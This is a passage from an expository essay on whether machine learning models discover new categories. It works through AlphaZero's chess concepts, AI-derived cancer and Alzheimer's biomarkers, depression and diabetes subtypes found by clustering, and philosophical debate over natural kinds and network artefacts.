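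A player with an extra queen usually wins, so any strong program's forecasts will rise with the number of queens, whether or not it has a concept of material. The order in which concepts became useful for predicting AlphaZero's forecast is more informative than the fact that they predict it. Material and space came first, at about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility came after 8,000 steps and mattered much more from 32,000, while imbalance never mattered much.

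Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, reached a similar order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. The version from step 64,000 seemed to him to understand king safety better, and it lost only one game in 100 to the step 32,000 version. Kramnik's judgment is useful because it concerns AlphaZero's moves, whereas a probe can find a concept that has no effect on them.

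### Openings that didn't follow human history

If the rules alone determined how players come to understand chess, AlphaZero might have repeated the history of human openings. It didn't. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each move. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2ᴴ equally popular moves. White has 20 possible first moves, so a player choosing at random has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

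| First moves | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally popular moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, end of training | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began by playing every opening move and then narrowed its choices, whereas people almost always advanced the king's pawn two squares at first and gradually added alternatives. This is partly because the archive of human games mostly contains games by fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's history includes its games as a beginner. AlphaZero settled on sensible openings quickly, mostly between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, soon after material began to matter in its forecasts.

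AlphaZero's preferences also depended on the training run. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, and many experts now consider them equally good. Two training runs gave knight to f6 a probability of about 90%, while two others gave pawn to a6 a probability of 86% to 89%. McGrath and colleagues measured piece values in three runs and found them much the same in each. The rules seem to lead every strong player to similar piece values while leaving several good openings to choose from.

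### Whether AlphaZero reasons like a grandmaster

A grandmaster examines only a small number of positions before moving. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in self-play, and *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a search with 10,000. But the network's prior, like a grandmaster's concepts, picks out the few moves worth examining. AlphaZero's search can then check those moves far more thoroughly than a grandmaster can, and override the prior.

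The amount of search can also change what a concept has to include. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe differed most from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position higher, Black's queen could be captured in a sequence of exchanges. They suggest that AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to predict how it will end. Stockfish searches further whenever pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula doesn't need to make that prediction. AlphaZero's measure of who is winning so includes some calculation that Stockfish leaves to its search.

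Later work on Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, has found more calculation inside the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues found that Leela had learned to look ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds, in the words of its subtitle, that "learned priors override look-ahead", so a network that can work out where a line leads may still favour a different move. The same paper measures how the moves each layer would favour would change Stockfish's concept scores, which comes closer than a probe to showing what a concept does.

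AlphaZero and grandmasters can also disagree about when a concept matters. In the published version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues describe a position in which White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues speculate that people have stronger expectations about which concepts apply in a given position, and that AlphaZero puts less weight on material. People also play against opponents who get tired or run short of time, which AlphaZero was never rewarded for exploiting.

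AlphaZero shares many of a grandmaster's concepts, but there is little evidence that it reasons with them in the same way. Researchers could learn more by choosing positions where general principles favour one move and long calculation favours another, then comparing grandmasters' mistakes with those AlphaZero makes when limited to a few simulations.

### Finding concepts without names

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity into parts without using labels, but most of the parts in later layers remained unexplained. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for concepts in AlphaZero's choices between lines of play:

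1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, and selected positions where the two preferred different moves. Whatever explains the difference must have come late in training.
2. They ran the search on each position and recorded the line that AlphaZero chose and some lines it rejected. They ignored pairs that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.
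3. They looked for a direction in the network's activity that scored higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. As written, the condition also allows a vector of all zeros, so the calculation must require some minimum difference.

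Suppose the activity is three numbers, (2, 7, 1) on the chosen line and (2, 3, 2) on the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line a score of 7 and the rejected line a score of 3, so it separates them using only the second number. For a plan that prevents something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality, because the concept should be weaker on the chosen line.

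One of the AlphaZero layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers. In a layer this large, some direction will separate almost any two lines of play, but it may mean nothing in other positions. They acknowledge that many of their vectors had this problem or represented concepts that players already knew, and they used two filters to remove such vectors.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each vector, they found other positions, which they called prototypes, where it separated chosen from rejected lines. They chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter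 removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Students learned the remaining concepts faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. But training on prototypes also improved the student's play on random positions, and did so more than training on random positions. Some of what the student learned was therefore general chess skill, and the prototypes may simply have been unusually instructive.

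The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and found the main directions in which its activity varied for each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from either set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this value was positive however many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, so about 17 of every 1,000 vectors passed both filters (1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 17.5).

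The novelty score may make a familiar idea look new. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, so directions from those games may fit the vectors better than directions from human games, even if people already know the idea. The score also compares concepts with what people have played rather than what they know, and a grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

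### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts that no other player studied, in three phases. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

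| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, but the scores imply about 9. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

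The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 (a measure of how far the average might be off by chance), but their own breakdown of eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a larger one. If each concept counts once, whole-number changes with that breakdown can average 0.85 only if the standard error is at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still unlikely to be luck but much less certain than the published figures suggest.

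The more serious problem is that the cause of the gain is unclear. The paper describes no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or who saw lines from unrelated positions. Practice could therefore explain some of the improvement, and so could learning that the natural move in these puzzles is usually wrong. A player who had narrowed a puzzle down to one natural move and two odd ones could use that lesson to raise the chance of guessing correctly from one in three to one in two, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think elite players are less susceptible because they already search for moves that aren't obvious. They call the study a proof of concept.

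Their test on networks had a better control, because it compared prototypes with random positions. The same comparison would work with people. Half the players could study prototypes of one concept and the other half prototypes of another, and then everyone could take the same test on both concepts. If each group did better on the concept it had studied, neither practice nor a taste for odd moves could explain the difference.

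The players' comments give some idea of what they might have learned. They described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever", "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed the bishop straight to e3, as most good players would. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, though the detour seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

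In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages and better-placed pieces, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what unites the two puzzles. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, so the new element may be knowing when to combine them. Or the vector may represent several ideas that happen to share a direction.

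### Why teaching can test a new category

Features are scored by how well they match expert categories, so a feature that tracks a category experts lack will always score badly, just as a meaningless one will. More recent chess research still relies mainly on comparison with what people know. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, checks a model's features against rules written in code and has three human players rate how consistent the features are. A feature that tracked an unfamiliar idea could easily get a low rating, because the players would not see what its positions had in common.

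Teaching avoids this problem because the learner doesn't need a name for the category. If someone studies a few examples and then does better on new ones, the examples must share something that carries over. A direction that only separated two lines in one position would fail this test, as would an arbitrary group of positions, provided a control rules out general improvement. The test therefore checks for something close to Slater's requirement for a natural kind, that some facts about a member can be used to predict others.

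The choice of learner also matters. Schut and colleagues' student networks were earlier versions of AlphaZero, with the same design and much of the same training, so they might learn distinctions that would be meaningless to other learners. Grandmasters are far more independent of AlphaZero. But a failure to learn a category is weak evidence against it, because the examples may have been too few or too hard, and the grandmasters had limited time.

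A category can also be easy to teach but not worth learning. Medical students learned Sauvages' species of disease and could apply them to new patients, although many of the species did not correspond to separate diseases. In chess, game results are a better check than agreement with the teacher. After the lessons, the grandmasters could have played out the test positions against a strong engine other than AlphaZero to see whether the moves they had learned got better results than the ones they would have played before.

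## Disease features and subtypes that experts lacked

Medical researchers can check a new category against patient outcomes, much as chess players could check AlphaZero's ideas against the results of games. A category that predicts survival in patients the model has never seen has some support, even if experts had no name for it. Researchers have proposed new categories from tissue slides, blood samples and brain scans. Some held up when tested in new patients, while others seem to have been largely artifacts of the method used to find them.

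### Breast cancer and the surrounding tissue

Pathologists grade breast cancer by how well the tumour cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei are and how many cells are dividing. In 2011, Andrew Beck and colleagues described C-Path, a program that made 6,642 measurements of each microscope image, including some of the stroma, the supporting tissue around the tumour cells. They trained a model to predict survival from the measurements in 248 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then tested it on 328 patients from Vancouver General Hospital. The model's score predicted survival in both groups, even after they allowed for grade and other known risk factors. Three stromal measurements were more strongly associated with survival than the model's measurements of tumour cells.

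The Vancouver result matters most because, with so many more measurements than patients, some were bound to predict survival by chance. Pathologists already knew about the stroma, but the standard grade did not include it. Programmers had also defined every measurement in advance, so C-Path could rank the measurements but couldn't add new ones.

### Colon cancer cells next to fat

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, gave their network no such list. They developed it on slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer at the Medical University of Graz in Austria, labeled only with how long each patient had lived and whether the cancer had killed them. They tested it on two other groups from the same hospital, 1,239 patients from the same period (1984 to 2007) and 738 from 2008 to 2013. The table shows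 the share of patients who had not died of the cancer after five years.

| Patients | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II, 1984–2007 | 89% | 73% |
| Stage II, 2008–2013 | 86% | 57% |
| Stage III, 1984–2007 | 76% | 41% |
| Stage III, 2008–2013 | 73% | 43% |

The network's AUROC for five-year survival was about 0.70 in the first group and 0.69 in the second. A model using nine standard facts, such as the patient's age and how deeply the tumour had grown, had an AUROC of about 0.68 in both. Adding the network's score raised this to 0.73 and 0.72, so the network's score contained information about survival that the standard facts left out.

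To find out what the first network's risk scores were based on, the researchers used a second network, which measures how similar two images look, to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups. They then calculated how much of each group appeared in each patient's tissue. The standard facts explained only 18% of the variation in the risk scores, whereas the 200 groups explained 73% to 80%. Ten of the groups alone explained about 60%.

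One group of patches showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which the researchers called the tumour adipose feature, or TAF. The network gave these patches an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest group. On its own, the amount of TAF in a patient's tissue predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first set of patients and 0.68 in the second. This was about 80% of the network's improvement over guessing in the first set and nearly all of it in the second.

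Tumours that grow through the bowel wall reach the fat outside it, so TAF might only have reflected a tumour's depth, which pathologists already record. But TAF still predicted survival when the researchers looked only at tumours in one depth category, T3. This weakens the depth explanation but doesn't fully rule it out, because T3 itself covers a range of depths.

The same procedure also found a much less convincing sign. Pathologists described another of the ten groups, which was associated with low risk, as out-of-focus areas with mostly low-grade tumour. Blur in a scan can't lower a patient's risk, so the low-grade tumour may explain the association, or blur may have been more common in slides from some kinds of patient. The association was statistically clear in the first set of patients but not in the second.

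### Pathologists who learned the sign

People could learn to recognize TAF. Wulczyn and colleagues showed 200 patches to two pathologists and three non-pathologists and asked whether each patch contained it. The pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time, and the non-pathologists between 90% and 95.5%. Teachability had also been the main evidence for AlphaZero's new chess concepts, but the correct answer there was whatever AlphaZero would play, whereas TAF also has to predict survival.

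Because recognising a sign in a small patch is easier than judging a whole slide, L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) had pathologists score TAF under conditions closer to routine practice. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports that these pathologists found TAF in 46% of colon cancers and agreed fairly well on whether it was widespread (kappa 0.69). Their scores predicted survival independently of other risk factors, both as a yes or no and as a graded amount. This is better evidence than the original study's, because the survival prediction no longer needed the network.

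Other pathologists found nearly the same sign by eye and called it SARIFA. They reported it in the same year as TAF, according to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*. SARIFA requires direct contact between fat cells and at least five tumour cells or one tumour gland, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. Reitsam and colleagues, whose team included researchers who had helped identify each sign, compared the two and found SARIFA in 117 of 175 published TAF patches and in none of 125 patches without TAF.

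This resembles Mayr's comparison of bird names and shares some of its weakness, because the network and the pathologists examined tissue stained in the same way. But both groups also compared their sign with survival, while the bird names were never tested against an outcome.

The difference between the two signs may matter. Among 138 cancers without SARIFA, 45 had TAF, and the patients with TAF did not do significantly worse than the others. If only direct contact is dangerous, the network's category is too broad and the pathologists' is better. But with only 45 TAF patients, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, and their overall survival did tend to be worse.

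Reitsam and colleagues also found that two genes involved in handling fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were more active in tumours with TAF. This may not be independent support, even though it comes from RNA rather than images, because the RNA came from whole pieces of tissue and both genes are highly active in fat cells. A sample with more fat could therefore show the same increase even if the tumour cells behaved no differently.

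A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined the studies of direct contact and found that this contact predicts worse outcomes in colorectal cancer. All the studies were retrospective, using stored slides from patients whose outcomes were already known. They support TAF and SARIFA as signs of risk, but a trial is needed to test whether patients live longer if doctors use these signs to choose treatment.

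### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The length of these pieces depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA, because DNA winds around bundles of protein that shield it from cutting enzymes. The DNA wound around one bundle, plus the short link to the next, is 167 bases long.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, examined a detector built on Pleiades. This is a model with 7 billion parameters from the company Prima Mente. It learned from human DNA and from methylation, chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes a cell uses. Prima Mente had trained the detector on blood from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The researchers then worked as follows:

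1. They trained probes on Pleiades' last layer, which showed that it represents both the methylation and the length of a fragment accurately.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the detector's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.
3. They calculated seven simple measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.
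4. They repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the Oxford data and kept the 11 measurements that came up at least 90 times.
5. They built a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted measurements, from these 11. They then tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA.

For comparison, they built classifiers the same way from methylation and from the mix of cell types that the DNA came from. The table gives the results in the second cohort.

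| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. The result for fragment length is promising, but its interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It also overlaps heavily with methylation's interval, so 25 people are too few to establish that fragment length is the better marker.

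The simple classifier makes the biological claim easier to test, because anyone can measure fragment length without Pleiades. If the finding holds up in larger groups, it won't matter whether another autoencoder would have produced the same nine features. The classifier is weaker evidence about how the original detector works. It shows that fragment length is enough for a moderately good diagnosis, but a causal test is still needed to show that the detector relies on length.

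How laboratories treat blood also affects fragment length. If a sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and add long pieces of DNA. If clinics handled patients' blood differently from that of healthy volunteers, a classifier could detect the handling, much as the pneumonia network detected the hospital. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking measurements within each person, which removes any change that affects all regions equally. The second cohort also helps, because doctors diagnosed its patients differently and laboratories may have processed its samples differently. But it would not expose a difference in handling between patients and volunteers that occurred in both cohorts.

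The final classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), which is mild evidence against a general effect of being a patient. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may still reflect something other than the disease being studied, and that only laboratory experiments could establish a mechanism.

The marker is only partly new. Cancer researchers were already using fragment lengths to detect tumours from blood by 2019, and their work helped Goodfire choose which measures to calculate. Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied these measures to Alzheimer's. Biologists therefore already had the category, and the analysis of Pleiades suggested using it for Alzheimer's.

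### Four types of depression

New subtypes are harder to establish than new signs, because a subtype also implies that patients fall into separate groups. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four "biotypes" of depression based on brain scans. Their work seemed to offer a way out of the circularity of judging scans by symptom-based diagnoses, since it looked for divisions within a diagnosis. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, describe the method roughly as follows:

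1. Scan 220 patients at rest and calculate how closely activity rises and falls together in each pair of brain regions. This gives about 35,000 connection measures per patient.
2. Keep the 180 or so measures that correlate most strongly with any of 17 symptoms.
3. Find a weighted sum of these connections and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible, then find a second such pair.
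4. Place each patient on a chart according to the two brain scores, and use a clustering algorithm to divide the patients into groups.

The resulting biotypes predicted who would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain. When the researchers used scans of another 92 patients to assign them to biotypes, the new groups had symptoms similar to the original groups'.

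Dinga and colleagues applied the same steps to 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. They again found extremely high correlations between brain measures and symptoms, and three groups fit the data best. They then checked how often the method would give such results if the data contained no real correlations or groups.

The first problem is how the connections were selected. Pairing 37,675 connections with 17 symptoms gives about 640,000 correlations to choose from. In 187 patients, the correlation between two unrelated measures typically differs from zero by about 0.07 (1/√187), but the largest few hundred out of 640,000 would exceed about 0.25 by chance. So even if no connection were related to any symptom, the 150 that Dinga and colleagues kept would all appear to be related to a symptom.

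The third step exaggerates this further. It chooses weights a and b to maximise

correlation(a₁x₁ + … + a₁₅₀x₁₅₀, b₁y₁ + … + b₁₇y₁₇)

where the x's are connections and the y's are symptoms. That is 167 adjustable weights for 187 patients, or about 1.1 patients per weight. Introductory texts recommend between 10 and 42 patients per variable. With so much freedom, the weights can fit the peculiarities of these particular patients.

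| | First pair of scores | Second pair of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the patients used to choose the weights | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average correlation in patients left out | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Probability of a correlation this high with shuffled symptoms | 0.64 | 0.99 |

For the last row, Dinga and colleagues randomly reassigned the symptoms among the patients and repeated both the selection and the weighting 1,999 times. Correlations of 0.99 were common in the shuffled data. The conventional test, which ignores the selection step, gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the original data.

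The clustering algorithm then returns groups whether or not the data contain any. If patients were spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, their variance would be 1/12. If the algorithm cut the scale in the middle, the variance within each half would be 1/48, so the two "types" would account for 75% of the variance. They would also differ in symptoms, because step three built the scale to follow the symptoms of these same patients.

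Drysdale and colleagues chose four groups mainly because four gave the highest value of an index that compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. In the Dutch data, three groups scored highest on this index. Dinga and colleagues simulated patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with no groups in it, and in 45% of the simulations the index was at least as high as in the Dutch data. Leaving out a single patient also changed the brain scores and therefore the groups.

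This is strong evidence against the method but weaker evidence against the biotypes. Dinga and colleagues say their study is not a direct replication. Drysdale's patients were all depressed and had not responded to treatment, whereas a quarter of the Dutch patients had only an anxiety disorder, and many were no longer depressed when scanned. Results from the original study's 92 extra patients also suggest a real link between brain and symptoms. Dinga and colleagues accept this, but they point out that a real link doesn't mean there are four types of patient. If the chance of responding to treatment changes gradually, dividing patients into types loses information. A patient's predicted chance could fall from 80% to 20% because they barely crossed a boundary between types.

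### Subtypes that passed more tests

*Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping* (Miranda, Paul and colleagues, 2021) covers 20 attempts to define or interpret psychiatric subtypes with brain scans. The results were inconsistent for every disorder, and most studies were proofs of principle. The review recommends testing whether the data contain any clusters at all before asking how many there are.

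In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scanned 801 patients at rest and during tasks. They replaced tens of thousands of brain connections with 41 measures chosen from earlier theory, and settled on six biotypes. The biotypes had a silhouette score of 0.065, on a scale where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping groups, but data simulated from a single group would rarely score as high (p = 0.016).

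These biotypes therefore passed a test that the Dutch ones failed, and using fewer measures on more patients made a spurious result less likely. But 0.065 is a very small separation. Rejecting a bell-shaped cloud also doesn't prove that groups exist, because a lopsided cloud without gaps could give the same result. Every solution with five or more groups passed, so the test didn't favour six in particular. When the researchers left out a fifth of the patients and clustered the rest again, agreement with the original groups averaged 0.35, where 1 is identical and 0 is chance.

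The biotypes differed in symptoms, performance on cognitive tests and response to treatment. The treatment results come from 250 patients spread over three drugs, a behavioural programme and usual care. Dividing these patients by six biotypes leaves an average of about eight for each combination of biotype and treatment, which is too few to base a treatment choice on.

In 2018, Ahlqvist and colleagues clustered 8,980 Swedish adults newly diagnosed with diabetes on six measures, including age, body mass index, blood sugar and estimates of how much insulin they made and how well they responded to it. They found five groups, then found similar groups in other Scandinavian cohorts. One group, whose members responded poorly to insulin, had a higher risk of kidney disease. Another, whose members made too little insulin, had more eye damage. A third had antibodies against the cells that make insulin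 and largely matched two diagnoses doctors already recognised, type 1 diabetes and its slower adult form.

Dennis and colleagues tested the other four groups in 2019, using data from two large drug trials. The groups reappeared and again differed in kidney disease and in response to drugs. But a patient's kidney function at the start predicted later kidney disease better than their group did, and simple clinical measures were better than the groups for choosing a drug. Ahlqvist's groups may still help to organise research or explain the disease to patients. For treatment, Dinga's objection to depression biotypes also applies here, although these groups replicated and the biotypes did not.

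### Whether clustering can find natural kinds

Philosophers have argued about what such groups could show even if the clustering succeeded. Mollema (2024), in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*, recounts a dispute that began when David Watson claimed that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms or something very similar. Tom Sterkenburg objected that the algorithm contributes little. Someone must first decide what to measure and what counts as similar, and a sensible grouping may owe more to those decisions than to the algorithm.

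The way an algorithm measures distance between patients can change which ones it groups together. In a simple example, patient A is 40 years old with a blood glucose of 5 millimoles per litre, B is 42 with 15, and C is 60 with 5. If the algorithm uses these numbers directly, A is about 10 units from B and 20 from C, so it groups A with B. American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre, which makes the values 90, 270 and 90. A is now about 180 units from B and still 20 from C, so the algorithm groups A with C, although the patients are the same. Researchers usually rescale their measures to avoid this problem, but they must then decide how much each measure should count.

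Sterkenburg also argued that clustering has no clear standard of success, and drew on a theorem that Jon Kleinberg published in 2002. Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can meet these three requirements at once:

- Multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the groups.
- Any possible grouping can result from some set of distances.
- Moving members of the same group closer together, and different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

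Watson replied that choosing the measures and checking the results are part of the method, and that researchers can judge clusters by whether they are stable and generalise to new data. On this view, some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds. Mollema thinks Sterkenburg asks for too much, because an imperfect method can still help scientists approach the right categories. But Mollema thinks Watson overstates how far ordinary thought picks out natural kinds. People call many liquids "water" even though they contain much besides H₂O.

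*Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a short comment from the German supercomputing centre HLRS, focuses on Watson's suggestion that researchers should corroborate clusters by other means, such as checking whether patients in different groups survive for different lengths of time. The comment argues that if clusters need such corroboration, the algorithm only constructs the groups, and researchers still have to find out whether they are natural kinds.

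The medical cases favour this division of labour. The same kind of clustering algorithm found groups both in Dutch patients' scans and in simulated patients with no groups, so other tests were needed to tell the two cases apart. Watson's criteria are useful but insufficient because, as Dinga and colleagues note, an algorithm can assign patients to stable groups even when the data contain no real clusters. The diabetes groups also generalised to new patients, but this does not show that sharp boundaries separate them. To support a natural kind in Slater's sense, researchers would need to show that group membership predicts things they did not use to define the group, and predicts them better than the original measurements do.

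### Why a successful classifier does not establish a kind

A classifier that learns from labels avoids some of these problems, because it has a clear standard of success. But *Natural Kinds and Machine Learning* (Ward, 2026) argues that scientists should not confuse this kind of classification with the scientific kind. Ward's example is the dispute over male and female brains. In 2015, Joel and colleagues argued that most brains are mosaics of features more common in women and features more common in men, and do not come in two types. Follow-up work showed that a classifier could still predict a person's sex from their brain with 69% to 77% accuracy, and a study of other data reported 93%, according to Mind Hacks' *No male and female brain types* (2017).

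Both sides' figures can be correct. Imagine 100 unrelated brain measures, each of which differs between the sexes by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. A classifier that used one measure would be right only 56% of the time. One that added up all 100 would be right 93% of the time, because the small differences accumulate while the random variation partly cancels out. But knowing someone's sex would do little to help predict any particular measure, and once the sex was known, knowing one measure would not help predict the others. The high accuracy would not make the two groups natural kinds on a theory that requires a kind's properties to predict one another.

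Real brain measures are not independent, and a single difference can affect many of them. *Not so binary or generalizable* (Lockhart et al., 2025) points out that men's and women's brains differ in average size, and that size influences the brain's structure and connections and drives much of the classifiers' accuracy. A classifier may therefore have learned that one group's brains tend to be larger.

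Ward argues that male and female brains are not natural kinds, using theories that define kinds by clusters of properties. Ward also thinks both sides of the dispute have made implausible assumptions about what a kind requires. Ward is more hopeful about some methods that learn without labels, if researchers apply them cautiously. By the same reasoning, even a perfect score from the Alzheimer's detector would show only that fragment lengths distinguish people with the diagnosis from people without it. Alzheimer's could still turn out to be several diseases, as dropsy did, if each changed the fragments in a similar way.

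### Discoveries and artefacts

People can see or measure TAF and fragment length. But the 200 groups of patches left 20% to 27% of the variation in the colon cancer network's scores unexplained, and some of that could come from patterns nobody would recognise. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) asks whether such patterns might be real discoveries.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner starts with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For instance, a network can label an altered picture of a panda a "gibbon" even though the picture looks unchanged to people. One early explanation was that networks are too sensitive to fine detail. Buckner notes that removing noise from a picture or rotating it defeated some of these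 attacks, but researchers soon found others that still worked.

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a network gave each one a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. A picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Yet the new network classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The alterations, which people couldn't see, must therefore have contained patterns that help predict what is in a photograph.

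Buckner argues that such patterns are not necessarily discoveries, even though they are more than random noise that the first network had memorised. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, but the camera produces it. Scientists usually treat such artefacts as obstacles even when they are useful for prediction, because a theory of sunlight shouldn't contain lens flares. Buckner thinks researchers need a theory of the artefacts that neural networks produce, so that they can tell which unfamiliar patterns belong to the world and which come from the network or the instrument.

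Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that any emerald not examined by that date is blue. People confidently expect green, partly because "grue" seems unnatural. If a network can predict well with categories that seem just as unnatural, then how natural a category seems is a less reliable guide to whether it will predict well.

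A discovery and an artefact can both predict well in one dataset, so success there can't distinguish them. It is more informative to measure the same patient's sample under different conditions. Researchers could scan one colon slide in and out of focus and see whether the network's risk score changes, or split a blood sample between two laboratories and compare the fragment lengths. An artefact of the scanner or laboratory should change between the two versions, while a sign of the disease should mostly remain. To check for artefacts of the network itself, researchers could train a network of another design on the same slides and see whether it responds to the same unfamiliar pattern. The two networks may still share a bias, so the pattern would also have to predict something that neither network learned from.
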